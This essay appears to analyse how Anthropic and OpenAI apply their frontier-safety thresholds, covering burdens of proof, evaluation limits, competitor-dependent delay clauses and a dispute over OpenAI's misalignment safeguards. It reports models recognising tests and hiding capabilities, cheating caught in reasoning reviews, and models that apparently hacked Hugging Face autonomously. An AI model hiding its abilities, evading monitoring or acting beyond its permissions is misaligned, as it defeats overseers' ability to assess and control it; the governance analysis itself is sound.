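Anthropic applied its older rule to Claude Opus 4, which it released on 22 May 2025, eight days after version 2.2 took effect. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In one of Anthropic's trials, participants tried to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, and those with the model scored roughly two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic said it had not determined whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. It therefore applied its ASL-3 safeguards, which include filters against dangerous requests and tighter security for the model's weights.

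Under a rule that required proof that the model had reached the dangerous capability, Anthropic would not have had to do anything in response to the same evidence. The precaution was also a fairly small burden, since the filters cover a narrow set of topics and the company could still sell the model.

The same rule was harder to apply to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The threshold, which version 2.2 calls AI R&D-4, was the ability to do the whole job of a junior remote researcher at the company. In the model's system card (the technical report that accompanies a release), Anthropic acknowledged that the model scored so high on most of the automated tests that they could no longer help to rule the threshold out. The finding mentioned earlier, that the model had not crossed the threshold, rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. None of them thought that the model could replace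 an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. This evidence was also why Anthropic admitted that such findings were becoming more subjective.

Surveys of this kind are weak evidence. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument, in its February Risk Report, that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. This claim was different from the finding about AI R&D-4, but it also relied on a staff survey. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because the sample was small, the answers were coarse and the framing was poor, and because its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted it because of its own tests, and because nobody had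 publicly reported since the model's release that it was automating research in any key field.

Version 2.2 required strong evidence that a model lacked the relevant skills, and it is doubtful that 16 opinions met that standard. Anthropic could answer that a different finding would have changed little. If the model had crossed AI R&D-4, the company would have needed ASL-3 security, which it already had, and a written case that it had dealt with the risks of a model pursuing goals of its own. The sabotage report it published with its determination made much of that case. So Anthropic did most of what the rule would have required while denying that the model had triggered it. This is reassuring about the model, but it leaves unclear what the rule means.

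OpenAI took the opposite course in the same month. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) classified a new programming model as High in cybersecurity, a level that roughly means the model removes existing obstacles to large-scale hacking. OpenAI did not have definitive evidence that the model was so capable. Its tests included hacking puzzles and attacks on simulated networks, and it considered strong results necessary but not sufficient for the High level. It applied the classification as a precaution because it could not rule the capability out. Critics later disputed whether it had also applied all the safeguards that go with the classification.

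OpenAI thus acted as if it had Anthropic's older rule, although the wording of its framework did not clearly require this. A critic who wants OpenAI to do the same for another model can point to what it did in February, but OpenAI could abandon this practice much more easily than a written promise.

OpenAI was at first unsure whether GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework, and later concluded that it had. That level covers, for example, a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. On 7 August, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the company "cannot rule out" that the unreleased model was at this level. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026)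 named Astra the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, and OpenAI limited access to the model's full cyber abilities.

OpenAI applied the stronger controls 25 days before the finding. The timing matters more at the Critical level than at the High level, because OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a Critical model during development. If OpenAI had waited until it could show that Astra was Critical, it could have spent those 25 days working on the model under weaker controls without breaking its own rule.

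### How the definition of the research threshold changed

In version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic described automated research partly as the ability to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could refer to either how fast models improve or how productive researchers are. In version 3.1, on 2 April, Anthropic clarified that it meant how fast models improve. It said publicly that the update did not significantly change the policy's substance, but acknowledged in the changelog "some substantive changes" to the definition, meant to better reflect its intent.

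The two readings differ greatly because doubling research work doesn't necessarily double progress. In version 3.4, Anthropic illustrates doubled progress with a developer that, in a normal year, triples both the computing power it uses and the efficiency of its methods, for a ninefold gain. Two such years would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so progress has doubled if the developer achieves that gain in one year.

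Version 3.4 also settled a case that the earlier wording had left open: AI tools could greatly speed up progress while the overall pace stays the same, because other sources of improvement are drying up. Anthropic decided that this would not count. Progress must now be twice as fast as the company would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice as fast as the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help, over at least three generations of models.

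Suppose that before AI contributed much to research, a developer's models improved by at most 10 points a year on some index. They now improve by 12 points a year, but would improve by only 6 without AI tools. Staff say that the tools make them five times as productive.

| What must double | Calculation | Threshold met? |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' productivity (one reading of version 3.0) | 5 times | Yes |
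| Progress, compared with what it would be without AI tools (a reading still open under version 3.1) | 12 ÷ 6 = 2 times | Yes |
| Progress, compared with both that rate and the fastest past rate (version 3.4) | 12 ÷ 6 = 2 times, but 12 ÷ 10 = 1.2 times | No |

The developer's models are the same in every row. Anthropic made the last change for a sensible reason. The threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and if AI only keeps progress from slowing down, progress may just continue at the same pace. But the reading Anthropic rejected would have given an earlier warning, since a developer that owes half its progress to AI could start to accelerate as soon as its tools improve again.

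The real figures are similar to the invented ones. METR spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's research in the autumn of 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used the company's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, about twice the gain they had reported with an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5. Over roughly the same period, Anthropic's benchmark scores had been growing at an estimated 1.9 times their earlier rate. Anthropic was very close to the threshold, which is based on progress, though the self-reports would have put it far beyond a threshold based on productivity.

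METR's 95 percent confidence interval for the figure of 1.9 ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so nobody could use these scores to prove or rule out that progress had doubled. Anthropic's older rule would have required a developer to treat the threshold as crossed, but a developer that waited for proof would not have done so. Anthropic itself only had to make a determination, and it reached opposite conclusions in August and November.

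In its August Risk Report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2 and found that its models had not met the threshold. Version 3.4 had taken effect about five weeks before the report and only a week before 15 July, the date of the models it covered. METR, which read an unredacted copy, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but thought it "plausible" that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own private figures. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by July. But Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the METR researcher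 Ajeya Cotra as thinking, based on later evidence, that Anthropic had already crossed it.

In documents for its stock market listing, Anthropic told investors on 2 November that it might "imminently" meet the threshold, and on 10 November that it had determined that the threshold was met. It based the determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The day before announcing this, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, because the system card is about a single model and the determination is about where the research is heading. By Anthropic's own account, then, the threshold was met only because the words "or expect" in the policy make expected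 progress count as well as observed progress.

On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. Its chief executive said that safety and security had to keep up with the pace of development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The measures that Anthropic plans for a company past the research threshold include detailed logging of its AI development, security research and tests of its models' behaviour, but not a pause of this kind. The pause therefore does not prove what the November determination required.

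### Why tests settle less than they seem to

A low score shows how a model performed for particular testers, and an attacker may get better performance from it. In its first policy, Anthropic tried to allow for this with a sixfold margin in effective compute and a fixed share of computing power for drawing out the model's best performance. It dropped those numbers in October 2024 because it did not think the science was mature enough to determine how large the margin should be. That was probably more honest, but it made the requirement harder to enforce. A critic can check whether a developer used 1 percent of its computing power on a test, but can only argue about whether it tried as hard as a realistic attacker would.

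Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among the limitations of its analysis that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. This is worse than random error because it affects dangerous models most. In the earlier example, a test detected a dangerous capability 70 percent of the time, and 7.7 percent of the models that passed were dangerous. If half of the dangerous models that would have been caught instead recognise the test and hide what they can do, the detection rate falls to 35 percent, and the share of dangerous models among those that pass doubles to about 15 percent. A second test of the same kind would probably fail in the same way.

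A test can also become saturated, meaning that models do so well on it that it no longer helps show whether they have reached a threshold. Under version 2.2, Anthropic could rule out both of its research thresholds by showing that a model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. But passing the test did not show that a model could do a researcher's job, so a pass could not settle whether a threshold had been reached. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's best task-based tests for automated research were saturated by August 2026, and the company was noticeably less confident in its finding that the risk was low. Harder tests would help for a while, but they take time to write, and models have been improving quickly.

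Even a good test may measure the wrong thing. METR's estimate of 1.9 depends on a benchmark index, which covers tasks that are easy to score. Research also involves choosing problems and noticing mistakes, and these skills may improve faster or slower than the index. The result also depends on which models are in the data. Mowshowitz observes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once and then continued at its old rate, but that this argument fails once the unreleased models are included. An outsider who has only public scores could therefore reach the wrong answer without making an arithmetic mistake.

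Benchmarks also reveal that models are improving faster only after the research that improved them is over. Zinner found that Anthropic admitted this in its filings. In October it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened, and a week later it added that this had happened before.

### Evidence that could do more

Trials with people give more direct evidence of a dangerous capability than tests of the model alone. Anthropic's trial with Opus 4 measured whether the model improved people's plans, and a similar trial in a laboratory could measure whether it improved what they could do. These trials are slow and expensive, and a model may be out of date before one ends. Even a large difference between people who had the model and people who didn't doesn't prove that the capability has been reached, unless the developer decided beforehand how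 large a difference would count.

Staff surveys would be easy to improve. METR recommended better framing, a larger sample and more finely graded answers. It also wanted Anthropic to report other evidence that would show a change earlier. Records of how staff use a model, such as how often they give it a whole project and how often they have to redo its work, would probably be more reliable than their impressions. Reported productivity rose twelvefold while measured progress rose less than twofold, which is a good reason not to rely on impressions alone.

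Testers can also look for signs that a low score is misleading. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to review the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI answered a checklist about factors that could have distorted the results. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reported that the review had caught many cases of cheating and had helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. The checklist made METR more confident in the measured abilities. However, a model might not write down its real reasoning, and the checklist's reliability depends on the developer's answers. METR expected that extending the approach to much more capable models would take considerable work.

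Evidence can also come from what happens after release. METR relied partly on the absence of reports that Opus 4.6 was automating research. That absence is useful evidence for a widely used model, because many people would notice and talk about such a striking ability. It is much weaker evidence for a model that only the developer's staff can use, and it always comes too late to inform the initial release decision.

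Direct access to a developer's internal evidence gives a fuller picture but not necessarily a definite answer. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that much of the confidential evidence its researchers saw had several plausible interpretations, and that both they and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine it. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed with many of their conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

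Only forecasts can establish a trigger before the danger exists, so the wording "observe or expect" is useful. But forecasts are easy to get wrong. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who studies these questions closely, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Anthropic has not published the forecasts behind its November determination, or said which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. A developer could make such a determination much easier to assess by writing down, before it trains a model, what score or speed it expects and what result would change its mind. A reviewer could then compare the forecast with what happened and decide how much weight to give the developer's next one.

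## Triggers that depend on what competitors do

Anthropic and OpenAI have made some commitments that depend on what their rivals do. Each company can test its own models to judge whether they are dangerous, but it can't test a rival's unreleased models or inspect the rival's security.

Anthropic justifies such conditions by saying that one careful company can't make the industry safe. In version 3.4 of its policy, in force from 8 July 2026, it argued that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

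Earlier versions also took competitors into account, but as an exception. A footnote to version 2.2 let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, points out that the company had always warned it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones.

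Version 3.0 made rivals' conduct part of the trigger. If each side has to prove the contract terms that help it, as the judge in *Akorn* preferred, Anthropic would previously have had to prove that a rival was careless before lowering its own safeguards. A critic who wants Anthropic to delay would now have to prove that Anthropic's rivals are far behind, or that they are all careful, and the critic probably knows even less about those rivals than Anthropic does.

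### Anthropic's three promises

Appendix A of version 3.4 sets out three promises about competitors. Two can require delay. Both of those concern "highly capable" models, meaning those Anthropic concludes have crossed its threshold for automated research.

The lead clause applies if Anthropic has or will imminently develop such a model, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". Anthropic must then delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

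Anthropic's November determination about the research threshold was based on what it expected from future models, and it arguably met the part of the trigger that concerns Anthropic's own models. Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications", and Zinner found no separate announcement on its website. If that part of the trigger is met, the duty to delay depends entirely on what Anthropic knows about its competitors.

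It is unclear what Anthropic would have to know, partly because the appendix does not define "soon". OpenAI hopes to have an AI researcher that can advance the field by March 2028, according to The Indian Express, and people could reasonably disagree about whether 16 months is soon. Anthropic also defined the research threshold partly by whether its models could replace its own researchers, and the policy has no method for applying that test to another company's models and staff.

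The lead clause also requires less evidence to end a delay than to start one. Anthropic needs clear evidence before it has to delay, but the delay lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". A plausible rumour that a rival had finished a powerful model might therefore end a delay, even though an equally plausible rumour that the rival's model had failed could not start one.

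The matching clause applies if Anthropic has "strong evidence" that every competitor that has, or will soon develop, a highly capable model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic must then match or exceed their overall level of protection, as far as it can tell, and delay until it does.

The word "all" makes this condition hard to meet. Suppose there are five such competitors, and Anthropic is 90 percent confident that each one has a strong argument. If its doubts about the five are unrelated, it can be only 59 percent confident that all of them do (0.9 to the fifth power). A single competitor without a strong argument would also release Anthropic from the duty to match the other four.

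The remaining promise, which Anthropic calls "general upleveling", applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that even one competitor has adopted a protection that is significantly better than Anthropic's and that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. That should be easier to prove, because companies like to advertise good safeguards, although they rarely publish what the safeguards cost. But the duty is also weaker, because Anthropic must only make a significant effort to catch up and need not delay anything.

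Neither of the clauses that can require delay covers a competitor that is both close behind and careless, however good the evidence. In the situations they do cover, Anthropic has no duty to delay if it lacks evidence about a competitor or if the evidence shows that the competitor is careless. Anthropic concedes in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell whether a clause applies, and says it will then use its best judgment.

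Anthropic can still choose to delay without such a duty. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model from November to January at the earliest. Dario Amodei described this as a proactive step and did not make it conditional on what competitors did.

The appendix doesn't specify who decides. Under the policy's general rules, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgment calls about how to interpret the policy, and that officer and the chief executive decide whether development plans can go ahead. The rules are stricter when Anthropic uses competitors as a reason to proceed. If it finds that AI is creating a high level of risk across the industry, and its case for continuing relies heavily on how little risk its own models add, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both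 approve the Risk Report. The report must also set out what Anthropic knows about its competitors' models and safeguards. Anthropic therefore has a burden of production here, but the policy sets no standard for how convincing the evidence must be.

Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode included the new policy in a list of complaints about Anthropic. He objected that the company had abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow or stop when it could not give enough assurance about risk. Mowshowitz reproduces the list in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Researchers at the research organisation GovAI were more sympathetic. They argued in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that it was better to be honest about constraints than to keep promises that the company would not follow in practice. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If that happened,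 Anthropic's matching clause would be even less likely to apply.

### What developers can know about each other

Anthropic would find it hard to get clear evidence about a competitor's research, since even its own has been hard to assess. METR had access to Anthropic's staff and internal data but was still unsure whether the company had crossed its research threshold by July. Anthropic has also been slow to notice acceleration in its own research.

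Outsiders see much less than METR did. Anthropic finished training three of the models in METR's study between July and October 2026 and had released none of them when the study appeared in November. A competitor using only public information in October would have judged Anthropic by its older models.

Publishing the study did not fully solve this problem. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic founder who responded to the study, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, he defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

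That is a sensible reason, but every leading developer has it. The best evidence of how fast a company is progressing is often a description of how it got so fast, which it wants to keep from its competitors. If they all keep that evidence secret, none of them can easily meet a "clear evidence" requirement about the others.

METR's arrangement suggests a partial solution, because METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk even though it couldn't publish much of the evidence. A reviewer with similar access to several companies could tell each of them whether the others were close to a threshold without explaining how they got there. The companies would have to trust the reviewer, whose answer might still be "plausible" rather than yes or no.

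### The lead clause with the opposite default

Anthropic could have written the lead clause the other way round:

*Once we have a highly capable model, or are about to develop one, we will delay until we can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained. We may stop delaying if we have clear evidence that a competitor has such a model or soon will.*

Suppose a developer is about to finish a highly capable model and can't yet make the required argument. One competitor has announced that it hopes to automate its research more than a year from now. Another has published nothing for months. The developer's staff think there is a 40 percent chance that one of these competitors will soon have a comparable model. Suppose also that "clear evidence" means 75 percent confidence.

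Under the clause Anthropic wrote, the developer is only 60 percent confident that it has the field to itself, so it need not delay. Under the reversed clause, it is only 40 percent confident that a competitor is close, so it must. The two versions give the same result only when the evidence is strong:

| Chance that a competitor will soon have such a model | Clause as Anthropic wrote it | Reversed clause |
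|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | Must delay | Must delay |
| 40 percent | No duty to delay | Must delay |
| 60 percent | No duty to delay | Must delay |
| 90 percent | No duty to delay | No duty to delay |

The better version depends on which mistake does more harm. By the same reasoning as for dangerous capabilities, requiring 75 percent confidence in a lead before delaying makes sense if a delay that lets a competitor overtake does three times as much harm as failing to use a real lead. The reversed clause makes sense if that ratio is reversed.

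Anthropic's argument about careless developers setting the pace is a reason to think being overtaken is very harmful. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, concedes that a company can still draw others towards better safety practices when it isn't the leader, though less strongly. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, uses this concession against Anthropic's case for staying at the front. If he is right, a needless delay does less harm than the actual clause implies.

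The default also affects how hard a developer looks for evidence. Under the actual clause, a developer that never investigates its competitors will never have clear evidence that they are behind, so it will never have to delay. Under the reversed clause, it has a reason to investigate, but also to exaggerate what it finds. Exaggeration is probably easier to deal with, since the developer would have to make a specific claim about a competitor, which the competitor could deny.

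The most serious objection to the reversed clause is that a competitor close behind could exploit it by saying nothing, which would keep the developer waiting. A time limit would reduce the damage. For example, the delay could end after 60 days unless the board renewed it and published its reasons.

### OpenAI's two conditions

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already has the opposite default for one question about competitors. Under version 2 (April 2025), OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in an area such as biology or cybersecurity if another developer produces a High or Critical system there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also find that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the change publicly. It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's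 and share information to support that claim.

OpenAI's safeguards stay as they are if it can't confirm what a competitor has done. The evidence it needs is also easier to get than Anthropic's, at least once the competitor has released its system, because Anthropic has to predict what competitors will build. OpenAI can use the released product, measure its abilities and see whether the product's safeguards are easy to get around.

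OpenAI's leaders still make the decision, and nobody outside the company has to agree that the confirmation was rigorous. The requirement to have stronger safeguards than the other developer isn't much protection if that developer has none, because even a weak filter would meet it. In that case, the main restraint is the finding about overall risk, which is easier to make once a dangerous product is on the market.

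In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI committed to stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" and start helping it if the project came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) before OpenAI did. OpenAI planned to work out the details case by case, and suggested a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years as a typical trigger.

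That figure describes the trigger, although it resembles the civil standard of proof. The Charter doesn't say how sure anyone must be that the chance is better than even, or who decides. The case-by-case agreements would need the other project's consent. A critic would have to show that the project was close to AGI, was ahead of OpenAI and had good enough values. OpenAI could dispute any of these claims, and it would go on competing until somebody settled the matter.

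In principle, OpenAI following its Charter could help trigger Anthropic's lead clause. If OpenAI decided that Anthropic was close to AGI and stopped competing, Anthropic would have much better evidence that it had a lead, and might have to delay. But OpenAI would have to act first, on evidence that Anthropic prefers to keep secret, and Anthropic would still need evidence about every other competitor.

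### The Iran deal's snapback

The 2015 nuclear agreement between Iran and six world powers contained the best-known example of a default that favours the party worried about cheating. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the United Nations Security Council lifted its sanctions through Resolution 2231. The other parties wanted the sanctions back if Iran broke the limits, but a new sanctions resolution would need nine of the Council's 15 votes, and Russia or China could veto it.

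The drafters got round the veto by having the Council vote on whether to keep the sanctions lifted, not on whether to restore them. Any state in the deal could notify the Council of what it believed to be "significant non-performance" by another. The old sanctions then returned automatically unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. A Russian veto of that resolution would only help to bring the sanctions back.

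The notifying state had to believe there was a violation but did not have to prove it to anyone. Iran's supporters then had to find nine votes and avoid a veto from Britain, France or the United States, so they effectively carried the burden of persuasion.

Britain, France and Germany gave notice on 28 August 2025. By then Iran had enriched uranium to 60 percent, above the deal's limit of 3.67 percent. On 19 September the Council rejected a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, with four votes for, nine against and two abstentions. A week later, a proposal by Russia and China to extend the arrangement by six months also failed, again with four votes in favour. The sanctions returned at midnight GMT at the end of 27 September.

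Iran did not deny exceeding the limits. It said it was lawfully responding to the American withdrawal from the deal in 2018 and to Europe's failure to deliver the promised economic benefits. Iran, Russia and China argued that the European notice was invalid, mainly because the Europeans had lost the right to use the mechanism by breaking their own promises and had skipped steps in the deal's procedure for resolving disputes.

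The Europeans replied that they were still participants, and that they had started the dispute procedure in January 2020 without resolving anything. Russia and China refused to recognise the reimposed sanctions, while the European Union restored its own.

The same weakness had appeared in 2020, when the United States tried to use the mechanism two years after leaving the deal. Thirteen of the Council's members objected, mostly because they no longer considered the United States a participant. The US government declared that the sanctions were back, and almost no other government agreed. The drafters had clearly specified what would happen if the Council did nothing after a valid notice, but not who would decide whether a notice was valid. The losing side could therefore accept the rule and deny that it had ever been triggered.

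A reversed lead clause would have the same problem. If a developer could end its delay by declaring that a competitor was close, somebody would have to decide whether the declaration met the conditions. The clause should also specify whether the developer can make the declaration after breaking its own promises, and whether the delay continues during a dispute over it.

### Proving that others have slowed

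The 2026 proposals for a coordinated slowdown raise this question but mostly do not answer it. In September, Amodei called for companies to host embedded evaluators, for democratic governments and industry to govern the pace of AI together, and for the United States to seek coordination with China. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call for a slowdown, according to The Indian Express, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed with it.

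Developers can support a slowdown without agreeing on what would prove that one had happened. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* reproduces a late October statement by Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, that the company was still working out "if or how" the ideas about pacing could become policy language. By early December, developers do not appear to have announced any agreement that made one company's slowdown conditional on proof of another's. The United States and China had set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but it is not a way to check how fast either country is developing AI.

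In November Amodei proposed a more specific limit, a waiting period during which a developer could not use a new frontier model to improve future ones. He recommended 60 to 90 days. Anthropic adopted a 14-day period, which it may lengthen, without waiting for competitors to do the same.

A waiting period would be a better condition for a joint slowdown than a promise to reduce the rate of progress, because it is easier to check. Even METR could estimate Anthropic's rate of progress only roughly. With access to a company's logs, a reviewer could often find out when a model was ready and whether anyone used it for forbidden work before the waiting period ended, although staff might disagree about when a model counts as new or which work improves its successor.

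Companies would still have to choose what happens when one of them accuses another of cheating. If an accusation released everyone unless a panel rejected it within 30 days, as with the snapback, no company would be stuck for long in a slowdown that others were ignoring. But a company that wanted to speed up could then end the agreement by making a weak accusation if the panel deadlocked. If the slowdown continued until somebody proved the violation, it would be harder to sabotage, but a company that hid its cheating well could gain months on its competitors. Setting a shorter deadline for producing the logs, and automatically releasing only companies whose competitor refused to produce them, would partly avoid both problems.

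## Proving that a commitment was breached

A critic who accuses a developer of breaking a safety commitment has to establish both what the commitment required and what the developer did. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking such a commitment over GPT-5.3-Codex, a new programming model. Much of the argument that followed was about what OpenAI had promised.

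### The accusation against OpenAI

OpenAI had classified the model as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment" of models at that level. These safeguards are meant to stop a model that acts against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging their research.

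The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them (Nolan, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, 2026). The group argued that this also broke SB 53, a California law that requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. Only the state can sue over such a breach, for up to $1 million per violation (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026).

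OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only when High cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy (roughly, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction). It had already taken this position in the system card it published with the model, where it conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and promised to make its intended meaning clearer in future versions. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests (tests of related abilities), and that internal experts, including the company's Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

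Nathan Calvin of Encode answered that the text did not look ambiguous to him. He thought OpenAI was claiming ambiguity to avoid admitting that it had not followed its plan or updated it before the release. The Midas Project added that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The group also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear wording before releasing the model.

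Nobody with authority over OpenAI appears to have ruled on the accusation by early December 2026. In February, the California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. Attorney General Rob Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. But the California Department of Justice's announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), concerns cybersecurity incidents, particularly one in July in which OpenAI's models hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. It does not mention GPT-5.3-Codex.

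### What the text meant

The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the framework's description of a risk, not in the requirement itself. A table in the framework lists dangerous abilities in one column, the risks they create in another and the safeguards in a third. For High cyber ability, the risk column describes a model that gets round OpenAI's monitoring and so weakens OpenAI's defences against every other risk. That description begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment without any such condition.

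OpenAI's reading has some basis. The last column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", so a reader could take each safeguard as a response to a risk in the column beside it. The only risk in that column that involves a misaligned model depends on autonomy, and it would be odd to require protection against something the model cannot do.

An appendix to the framework counts against this reading. It lists several claims OpenAI can use to show it has dealt with misalignment. One is that the model can't carry out tasks autonomously, which OpenAI would need to support with tests that "show the model cannot act autonomously". If a model without autonomy never needed these safeguards, there would be little reason to list its lack of autonomy as a way to meet the requirement. A blog post from before the dispute, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, also described cybersecurity as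 "the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment". This fits the critics' reading slightly better, although it was a passing remark.

The critics probably have the better reading. But autonomy matters on both readings, and the practical difference is who has to prove it:

| Evidence about the model's autonomy | OpenAI's reading | Critics' reading |
|---|---|---|
| Shows that the model has it | Safeguards required | Safeguards required |
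| Inconclusive | No safeguards required | Safeguards required |
| Shows that the model lacks it | No safeguards required | OpenAI can meet the requirement by showing this |

Both sides could argue from the public text about what a safeguard requirement means, but only OpenAI has any drafts or internal messages that show what its staff intended. The framework gives the Safety Advisory Group the final word when it is unclear whether a model is covered, but it has no rule for resolving doubts about the meaning of a safeguard requirement. OpenAI's leaders make all final decisions about release, so OpenAI's reading prevails in practice unless its board or someone outside the company can overrule it.

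### Whether the model had the autonomy

OpenAI held most of the evidence about autonomy, but it acknowledged in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy. It said it had to rely on proxies such as TerminalBench, in which a model carries out tasks by typing commands into a computer.

OpenAI also treated doubt about the two abilities in opposite ways. It classified the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, but treated the model as lacking long-range autonomy because "we do not yet have evidence" of it. If OpenAI had used the cybersecurity rule for autonomy too, it would have had to apply the safeguards even on its own reading, unless it could rule out autonomy without a robust test.

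The two abilities also overlap. A model can reach the High level by automating cyberattacks from start to finish against reasonably well-defended targets, and OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this. A model that can do this meets most of the framework's definition of long-range autonomy. OpenAI could answer that the definition also covers tricking people when an attack requires it, and that its simulated networks were easier to attack than real ones.

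The results in the system card are mixed. The model succeeded in 12 of 15 simulated attacks, and OpenAI itself wrote that the model's performance suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". American government testers saw it keep making progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours. But it solved none of the problems in the security company Irregular's test of multi-stage attacks, and in other Irregular tests it often asked for hints or gave up, contrary to its instructions. A fair decider could easily find this evidence inconclusive, and OpenAI would then win only if the decider accepted its reading of the commitment over the critics'.

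Events in July strengthened the critics' case against OpenAI's later models. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* that the models that hacked Hugging Face had apparently operated independently for days. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had also classified as High in cybersecurity. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, argued that the model behind the hack clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were now. The hack doesn't prove what GPT-5.3-Codex could do five months earlier. But OpenAI can hardly use the same defence for GPT-5.6 Sol, so a dispute about that model would mostly concern whether the safeguards existed.

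### Whether the safeguards existed

For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI came close to conceding that they did not. It had monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact. It acknowledged in the system card that this did not prevent harm in a way "adequate for a Safeguards Report", the document in which OpenAI must describe its protections and how well they work. It also wrote that its cybersecurity preparations had so far focused mainly on misuse by people.

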